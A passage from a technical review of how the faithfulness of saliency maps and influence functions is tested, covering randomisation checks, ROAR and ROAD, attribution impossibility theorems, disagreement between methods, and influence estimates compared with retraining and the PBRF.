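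The new version of the test reversed one of Adebayo and colleagues' main conclusions by ranking guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and data. Every method responded to randomisation to some degree, which is enough to pass Binder and colleagues' yes-or-no version of the test. Purely random maps scored lower than in the original test but did not always score lowest.

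Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give nearly the same result after small disturbances to the input or model, and a different result after severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test averaged 0.61, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65 across 16 combinations of network, data and explanation methods. The improvement is small, and a ranking from any of the three deserves little confidence.

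Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that results also depended on how they drew the random weights. In their image experiments, every method that leaves backpropagation unmodified was sensitive to randomisation, as was DeepLIFT.

Researchers still use the test, with better controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting weather models, randomises the model with five different seeds. It compares the trained model's explanations with those of the random models and with the input itself. The comparison with the input would reveal a map whose shape comes mainly from the input, as is partly true of the integrated gradients of an MNIST digit. *GNN-VIEW* also compares the random models' explanations with the input, which shows how much resemblance to expect from a model that has learned nothing.

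## Do saliency maps predict what happens when features change?

Randomising a network's weights can show whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. People usually also want the map to predict what the model would do if a highlighted feature were different or absent. The input gradient predicts the effect of infinitesimal changes exactly, but removing a feature is seldom a small change.

The flat function from the first section, $\min(x,1)$, has a gradient of 0 at $x=2$, but setting $x$ to 0 lowers its output by 1. Integrated gradients give a score of 1 with a baseline of 0 and a score of 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5. With a baseline of 3 the score is 0, because the function is flat between 2 and 3. Each score correctly predicts the effect of replacing 2 with that baseline, so the method is right only if the baseline is the replacement the user has in mind. On a chest X-ray, for instance,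 a black baseline replaces tissue with something that looks like air.

With more than one feature, integrated gradients may fail to predict the effect of changing a single feature, even with the right baseline. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,1)$, with the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients give each feature 0.5. The sum is correct, since setting both features to 0 lowers the output by 1. But 0.5 is the wrong prediction for setting either feature to 0 alone, which leaves the output at 1 because the other feature is enough to keep it there.

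Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, compare integrated gradients with occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and measures the fall in output:

$$\text{Occlusion}_i = f(x)-f(x_{-i}).$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the input with feature $i$ replaced. In the two-feature example, occlusion gives both features a score of 0, which correctly predicts the effect of removing either one alone but not of removing both. If the effect of removing both is predicted by adding the two scores, no choice of scores can be correct for all three removals.

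### Deletion and insertion

Researchers often test a saliency map by removing features in the order it ranks them. In the deletion test, they replace the highest-ranked part of the image with a filler such as black, record the model's confidence in its original answer, and continue down the ranking until nothing is left. If the map is good, the confidence should fall early, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better.

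Suppose an image has four patches and the network is 90% confident in its answer. If deleting the patches in the order given by one map lowers the confidence to 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the area under the confidence curve is 0.275. If another map's order lowers it to 80%, 70%, 40% and 10%, the area is 0.6. The first map scores better because its area is smaller.

These tests have a serious weakness, because an image with blocks of pixels blanked out is unlike anything the network saw in training (it is "out of distribution"). In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet photographs with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the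 information needed for the task was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar. A map can do well in a deletion test because removing the pixels it ranks highest quickly makes the image unfamiliar, even if the network does not rely on those pixels.

Hooker and colleagues also built a small dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the 4 informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone, which is the correct result.

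### Removing pixels and retraining

Their test for real images is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

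A larger drop in accuracy is supposed to indicate a better map. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition on three photo datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and, separately, pixels selected by an edge detector. Neither method uses the model.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, on all three collections and at every level. Networks classified images more accurately when the pixels ranked most important were removed than when the same number of random pixels were removed. The three methods also did no better than the edge detector. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similar result on CIFAR-10. When integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a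 variant of DeepLIFT) was used to select the pixels to remove, retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from noisy copies of an image, was also worse than random, and for gradients and integrated gradients it was worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random on every dataset. Squaring the scores of a single map, without averaging, raised the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring changes the order of the scores only when some are negative, so part of the original failure probably came from treating pixels with large negative scores as the least important.

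### The retrained model is a different model

ROAR does not measure how the original network responds to a removal. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR scores a series of new networks, so its results reveal more about which features matter in the dataset than about the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues concede that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, they argue, the pixels were either unimportant or redundant.

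Redundant features are a problem for ROAR. In the earlier example, two features are always equal in the data, such as a cow and the grass around it. If the original model is $2x_1$, a faithful map ranks $x_1$ first. But if $x_1$ is removed, the retrained model learns $2x_2$ and loses no accuracy. ROAR would therefore give this map the same result as an unfaithful map that ranked $x_2$ first. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features at several levels, so that accuracy eventually falls when both copies are gone. This reveals the redundancy but not which copy the original model used.

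Another problem is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the label, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. For example, a network might be trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map marks as important leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can learn to predict the label from the hole's position. Accuracy then stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

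They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the image after filling in. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask would add to the filled image. If the filler is a single fixed colour, anyone can recover the mask from the filled image, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask counts towards the result.

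In practice, the masks leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks without pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. This may help explain why several methods did worse than random in ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

### Filling in the gaps

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of $\tfrac16$ and each diagonal one $\tfrac1{12}$. Where neighbours are also missing, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. ROAD then adds a little random noise to make the filled pixels harder to recognise.

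Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods by removing the most relevant pixels first and by removing the least relevant first, then compared the rankings. They also compared rankings with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
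| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients was the best of four related methods under both removal orders when removed pixels were replaced with neighbour averages, but with the fixed colour it was the worst under one order and the best under the other. With neighbour averages, retraining hardly changed the rankings, so ROAD skips it. This cuts the computing time to less than 1% of ROAR's. It also means the test runs on the original network, which answers the objection in *GANMEX*.

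Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAD shares ROAR's bias toward blurry masks. They altered finished saliency maps without using the model or the data again. This cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved ROAR scores, and they traced the improvement to that bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* likewise found that smoothing its own maps raised their ROAR results to the level of the best methods.

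A likely reason is that removing a compact region also removes the neighbouring pixels from which a network could guess the missing ones, while removing scattered pixels leaves those neighbours in place. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, the highest-scoring methods also tended to remove whole objects. A blurred map may better predict the effect of removing a region, since reducing the noise in a prediction can improve it without adding information. But a higher score does not show that the method provides more information about the network.

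Researchers still use ROAD. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it because ordinary deletion and insertion can leak information through the shape of the removed area. The paper's method had the best overall ROAD score on three ImageNet classifiers. The paper also treats overlap between the maps and object outlines as evidence of faithfulness. This evidence is weaker because a network may rely on the background, in which case a faithful map would highlight areas outside the outline.

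### Do gradients highlight what separates the classes?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most gradient maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They kept only the top-ranked $k$ pixels of every image, set the rest to zero, and trained a new network. They then did the same with the bottom-ranked $k$ pixels. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

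$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top } k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

It should be positive if the assumption holds and zero on average for a random ranking. A negative value means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful.

The experiments used four image datasets and several kinds of network. For a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, DiffROAR was positive at every level below 100%. Other ordinary networks violated the assumption, some of them grossly. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them, satisfied it reasonably well. The results also held for gradients of the loss, so they do not depend on the arbitrary shift that Srinivas and Fleuret found in logits. But DiffROAR retrains networks on images with zeroed pixels, so the masks can leak the class here too.

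Their other experiment avoids this problem because the relevant pixels are known in advance. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the label, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for every label. The digit is at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. Gradients highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks but only the digit in adversarially trained networks.

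Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images as well as where it is in this one. They proved that this occurs in a very wide network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of the data. A network that has learned to detect digits in both positions may well respond to a faint stroke added to the uninformative block, and the gradient correctly measures that response. It is a mistake, however, to read the map as showing which parts of this image produced the answer.

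### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients and SHAP evaluate the model beyond the immediate neighbourhood of an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proved that this can make them useless for questions about how the model behaves near the input, although many users consider them more reliable for the same reason.

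Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher value of one feature would raise or lower the model's output. The applicant sees only the feature's score. The theorem has three main premises:

- **Completeness.** The scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if the baseline is a set of inputs.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
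- **A rich model class.** The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

At least part of the baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Under these conditions, any rule for choosing between the two hypotheses from the score satisfies

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1,$$

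where specificity is the chance of being right if the first hypothesis is true and sensitivity is the chance of being right if the second is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Three one-feature models show why. Each is a straight line from 0 to 1.5 and another straight line after that. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Complete score | Gradient at 2 |
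| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | 1 |

A and B have the same score, but raising the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C behave identically between 1.5 and 2.5, but their scores have opposite signs. When a model has only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0, so the score contains no information about the slope at 2. By linearity, the same argument applies to a model that receives many features but uses only one.

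A score of zero can mislead in the same way. If C's output at 0 were 1, its score would be 0 even though its output would still rise with the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival, but that conclusion does not follow from the scores alone.

### How much the theorem rules out

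Specificity and sensitivity here refer to the worst model in the class, so a rule that worked for nearly every network people train would still count as failing if it failed on one contrived network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages, using functions of the form $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They checked whether the score at $x=1$ has the same sign as the slope. For a range of baselines, the signs differ for between a quarter and a half of the functions.

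They ran experiments on five tables of data, such as credit applications and wine measurements, and three collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and explained 20 test examples. They asked whether raising a feature increased the network's output on average, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the true answers, they changed the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies of the example.

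SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zeros, but both baselines often gave results near chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, and people who use saliency maps usually care about whole regions.

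The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always use a gradient to determine whether a model is sensitive to a feature, if the changes are small enough. The theorem also does not cover linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. Even where the theorem applies, complete scores still have the correct sum.

Their alternative is to run the model. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, choose $n$ values in that range at random and check whether any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This never reports an effect that isn't there. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature and the range has size $\delta$, the chance of finding a real effect is at least

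$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five runs of the model are enough to detect the effect at least 92% of the time. The same kind of search over 10 features that may interact needs about 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries therefore suit specific questions about a few features. A saliency map may still help in choosing which features to query.

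Other theorems show conflicts between faithfulness and stability. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that a continuous attribution method can fail to give the right direction of change near a model's decision boundary, where that direction should switch. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete across many equally good models trained on correlated features. Complete here means that the ranking has no ties, not that scores add up. For example, a faithful ranking must put $x_1$ first for the model $2x_1$ and $x_2$ first for the model $2x_2$, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. Leaving the two features tied avoids the contradiction but gives the user less information.

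### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. All but one thought the sizes of scores could not be compared between methods.

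Krishna and colleagues developed six measures from these concerns, including top-k overlap, and used them to compare six explanation methods across eight models and four datasets. The methods often disagreed on tabular, text and image data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

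Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. In the table above, model C's score from the baseline is −2 and its gradient is 1, because moving from 0 to 2 lowers the output while moving slightly above 2 raises it. One interviewee described a similar conflict between two explanations of a rejected loan, where a past bankruptcy counted towards the rejection in one and against it in the other, and called it a clear disagreement. The user can resolve such a conflict by deciding which change matters.

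Saliency methods can also agree without being faithful to the model. For $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ at (1, 1), the gradient and occlusion both give each feature a score of zero, but setting both features to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This is a reason for caution about *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement through training. If training makes the model closer to linear, the methods will agree because they are all more accurate, but otherwise they may agree and still be wrong.

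### When tests of faithfulness disagree

The tests can also conflict, as Shanklin and colleagues prove for three common measures. Infidelity is the average squared error of the changes in output predicted from the scores. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when the model is given only the top-ranked features, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are missing.

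In their example, a model has four features and an output of 20. Removing each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness computed from the top two features of each.

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
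| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores better on one of the measures. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features aren't enough to support the prediction, since the model outputs 1 when given only those two. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on the explanation's intended use.

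United States law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the record of credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

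Scoring features by the effect of replacing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, replacing one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat such joint effects, but they think the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to explain where the applicant fell short.

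### Testing maps of breast scans

Even a single criterion can give different results depending on how researchers apply it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran the deletion test on 116 scans, removing 5% of the patches at a time. They removed patches either by replacing them with black, white or the scan's minimum intensity, or by attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore them.

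The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four of the methods and for random removal. Lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that also uses gradients. The other three methods combine gradients with the network's internal activations or attention weights.

| Ranking | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
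| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method was about as good as random removal, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, all four were clearly better than random. Removing random patches lowered the network's confidence much faster when the patches were black, which suggests that much of the drop came from the unfamiliar filler and that a good ranking could therefore add little. Poolpol and colleagues therefore recommend attention masking, which keeps strange pixel values out of the scan. A network may still need training on partly masked inputs before its outputs on them are meaningful.

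Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changed with the filler, but the evidence for this is weaker at the top of the ranking, where it matters most. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were consistently the best two methods. They changed places, but their confidence intervals overlapped under every filler.

Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over attention rollout came from explaining a chosen class, which attention rollout does not do. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475 (lower is better). That is worse than attention rollout's 0.413 and close to the 0.512 of random removal.

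Methods whose maps looked equally convincing also scored differently on the tests. In a malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their deletion areas with attention masking ranged from 0.336 to almost 0.45 across the test set.

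## Do influence functions predict retraining?

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) calls influence functions "in a sense inherently 'faithful'" because they reveal the training examples most responsible for a prediction. The derivation supports this for tiny changes in an example's weight, provided that the training loss has a single minimum and training has reached it. But the paper also uses the scores to predict the effect of a larger change, removing an example entirely. If an example's score is positive, the paper explains, the model should become less confident in its prediction without that example. Retraining the model without the example can test this.

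One study tested influence functions by retraining BERT, using 10,000 training examples for each of two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each test example, the study removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence scores, retrained the model and measured the change in its confidence. It did the same for the most negative scores, the scores nearest zero and a random 10%, with five random seeds.

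| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, film reviews | Change in confidence, sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most positive scores | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most negative scores | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random | −1.67% | +0.13% |

Influence functions found 1,000 examples that together supported the prediction. Individual scores could still be badly wrong, because errors tend to average out in such a large group. This matters because an explanation usually shows only the top few examples.

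### Removing one example at a time

Basu and colleagues first tested individual scores on Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers, using networks small enough to compute the Hessian over the parameters exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, removed one training example, and continued training from the same parameters for 7,500 steps. They then compared the change in loss on the test flower with the highest loss to the influence function's prediction.

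For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell in deeper networks, where the training loss curved more steeply. Approximating the inverse Hessian made little difference, so most of the error must have had other causes.

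They then tested larger networks on images, using the 40 training images with the highest influence scores for each test image. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, except in one column, which uses a test image with median loss.

| Network | MNIST | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
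| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG-13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small network has 2,600 parameters and follows the design Koh and Liang used to argue that influence functions work for deep networks. The larger networks had much lower correlations on MNIST. Weight decay raised the correlations for every network there, but on CIFAR-10, VGG-13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without it.

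Small differences in the table mean little, because each entry describes a single test image. In a separate experiment with the small network on a tenth of MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Correlations were also much lower for training images around the 30th percentile of influence scores than for the most influential ones. This matters less for an explanation that lists only the top examples, but a correlation of 0.22 within the top 40 means their order is nearly arbitrary.

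The worst results came from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, picked two test images at random and computed the influence of every training image on each. They removed the 50 most influential images one at a time, training for two more epochs (passes through the data) after each removal. For both test images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was below 0.15.

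Basu and colleagues then trained the original network for two more epochs on all the data. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing a single image among 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect as large as 0.679, so the effect of the extra training could easily hide it. The ImageNet correlations therefore partly reflect noise in the retraining measurements, and Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead.

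### Objections to the test

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) suspect that the testing procedure caused much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the rank correlation. They confirmed that the largest curvature grows with width and depth, but larger curvature was not associated with worse influence estimates.

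The replication by Epifano and colleagues was not exact, because they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. With the other layers frozen, the problem is close to logistic regression on fixed features, regardless of the network's depth. Influence functions work well on logistic regression, so this design would tend to hide any errors that depth causes in the influence estimates.

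They next object to rank correlation itself. They show two sets of estimates that both score about 0.85, although one matches the true changes in loss apart from scale and the other deviates widely. This is a good reason to distrust a high rank correlation, but it doesn't justify dismissing a low one.

Epifano and colleagues also question the shortcut of continuing from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues had defended it by comparing the two procedures and finding small differences in the parameters and similar correlations. Epifano and colleagues found that the test loss during the additional training settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where it started. An influence function can't predict such a jump, because it describes only the neighbourhood of that minimum.

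Their last point is that one example has less weight in a larger dataset. Removing it changes its weight by $1/n$, which is about 0.007 for Iris and 0.00002 for MNIST. If most examples have an effect smaller than the noise in training, ranking them by that effect has little meaning, and presenting the ranking as an explanation suggests differences that nobody could measure.

Epifano and colleagues also found poor correlations for LeNet and VGG-13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that, because the tests are flawed, there is no evidence that influence functions are unfaithful to these networks. But flawed tests can't support the claim that the scores are inherently faithful either.

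### Five sources of mismatch

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts and measures each one.

The warm-start gap arises because an influence function starts from the trained parameters, while retraining from scratch starts from the original initialization. With a strictly convex loss, both lead to the same minimum. The loss of a large network has many minima, and where training ends depends on where it starts. For example, $(\theta_1+\theta_2-1)^2$ is zero at both (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), but if it starts at (1, 0) it stays there.

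The proximity gap comes from damping, which is equivalent to penalising the squared distance from the trained parameters. A damped influence function therefore estimates the result of retraining with that penalty, whereas ordinary retraining has no such penalty.

The non-convergence gap appears when engineers stop training before the model converges. Continuing without one example then changes the model both because the example is missing and because the model trains for longer. The shift of 0.679 on ImageNet came entirely from the longer training.

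Linearisation error comes from approximating the true curve with a tangent. It was the only source of error in the estimates for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10.

Solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, for instance with too few steps of LiSSA.

Bae and colleagues call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence parts "gaps" because they reflect a difference between two interventions. Only linearisation and the solver introduce errors in estimating the effect of a given intervention. To measure all five parts, they removed 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the networks' outputs on the training data. All five were small for logistic regression. For image classifiers, an autoencoder and a two-layer transformer, the three gaps dominated, and for most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller. Non-convergence was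 the largest part for the transformer, which they had trained for only 10 epochs because it soon began to overfit.

### The proximal Bregman response function

If the gaps reflect a different intervention, it should be possible to define that intervention and test influence functions against it. Bae and colleagues do this with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped and $f(\theta,x)$ the network's output. The PBRF for removing example $z$ is

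$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta_s,x_i)\big)-\frac1n L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2 .$$

The first term penalises changes in the predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which for a loss $\ell$ and a label $t_i$ is

$$D_i(y,y_s)=\ell(y,t_i)-\ell(y_s,t_i)-\nabla\ell(y_s,t_i)^\top(y-y_s).$$

The Bregman divergence measures how far the loss at the new prediction $y$ lies above the tangent at the old prediction $y_s$. It is zero if the prediction stays the same and can't be negative if the loss is convex in the prediction. For squared error and cross-entropy, the first term has the same effect as training on the network's own predictions instead of the original labels. The current parameters therefore already minimise it, even if training stopped early.

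The second term subtracts the loss on $z$, which cancels that example's share of the training loss. The third is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters close to $\theta_s$.

Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops at $\theta = 3$ instead of reaching the mean, 4. With squared error and no damping, the first term is $\frac12(\theta-3)^2$. The table shows how much the parameter changes when each example is left out.

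| Example removed | Retraining to convergence | PBRF | Influence estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.00 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +1.67 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 3 | +1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −2.33 | −1.75 |

Finishing the training on all four examples would raise the parameter by 1. Every number in the retraining column includes that rise, but the PBRF values do not. Each influence estimate is three quarters of the PBRF value because of linearisation.

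All three columns rank the examples in the same order because finishing the training adds the same amount to each row. Han and colleagues cite a similar argument, that every score is off by the same amount, to justify using influence functions on a network that has not converged. But in a real network, each retraining run may add a different amount, which can change the ranking completely.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates for five networks on MNIST with the actual changes in test loss under each kind of retraining and under the PBRF. The table gives the rank correlations.

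| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG-13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates were essentially unrelated to the results of retraining from scratch, but they matched the PBRF well for every network except LeNet. Even for LeNet, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which accounts for the size of the changes, was 0.93. With about 20 examples per network, a rank correlation has a margin of roughly 0.2 either way when the true value is zero, so the differences among the networks in the first column are not meaningful.

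These correlations with retraining are lower than those in Basu and colleagues' study, probably because Bae and colleagues removed random examples instead of the most influential ones. Removing a random example usually has a smaller effect, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

In MLPs trained on a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts of the mismatch, so they did not reproduce the effect of depth. Linearisation error was lower in wider networks, although Basu and colleagues had found that influence estimates got worse with width. Both studies found that weight decay helps in such networks on MNIST.

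### Is agreement with the PBRF enough?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile, because they accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. This can be a legitimate defence, as it is for gradient maps, since faithfulness depends on the intervention. But Han and colleagues interpreted their scores as the effect of removing a training example, as most users probably do, and agreement with the PBRF doesn't make that interpretation correct.

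The three gaps also differ in how much they matter. The non-convergence gap is mostly a flaw in the benchmark, since someone who asks about one example does not want the answer to include the effect of longer training. The warm-start gap is more serious. If the example had been absent from the start, the model might have ended up at a different minimum, and starting from a model that has already learned from the example leaves out that possibility.

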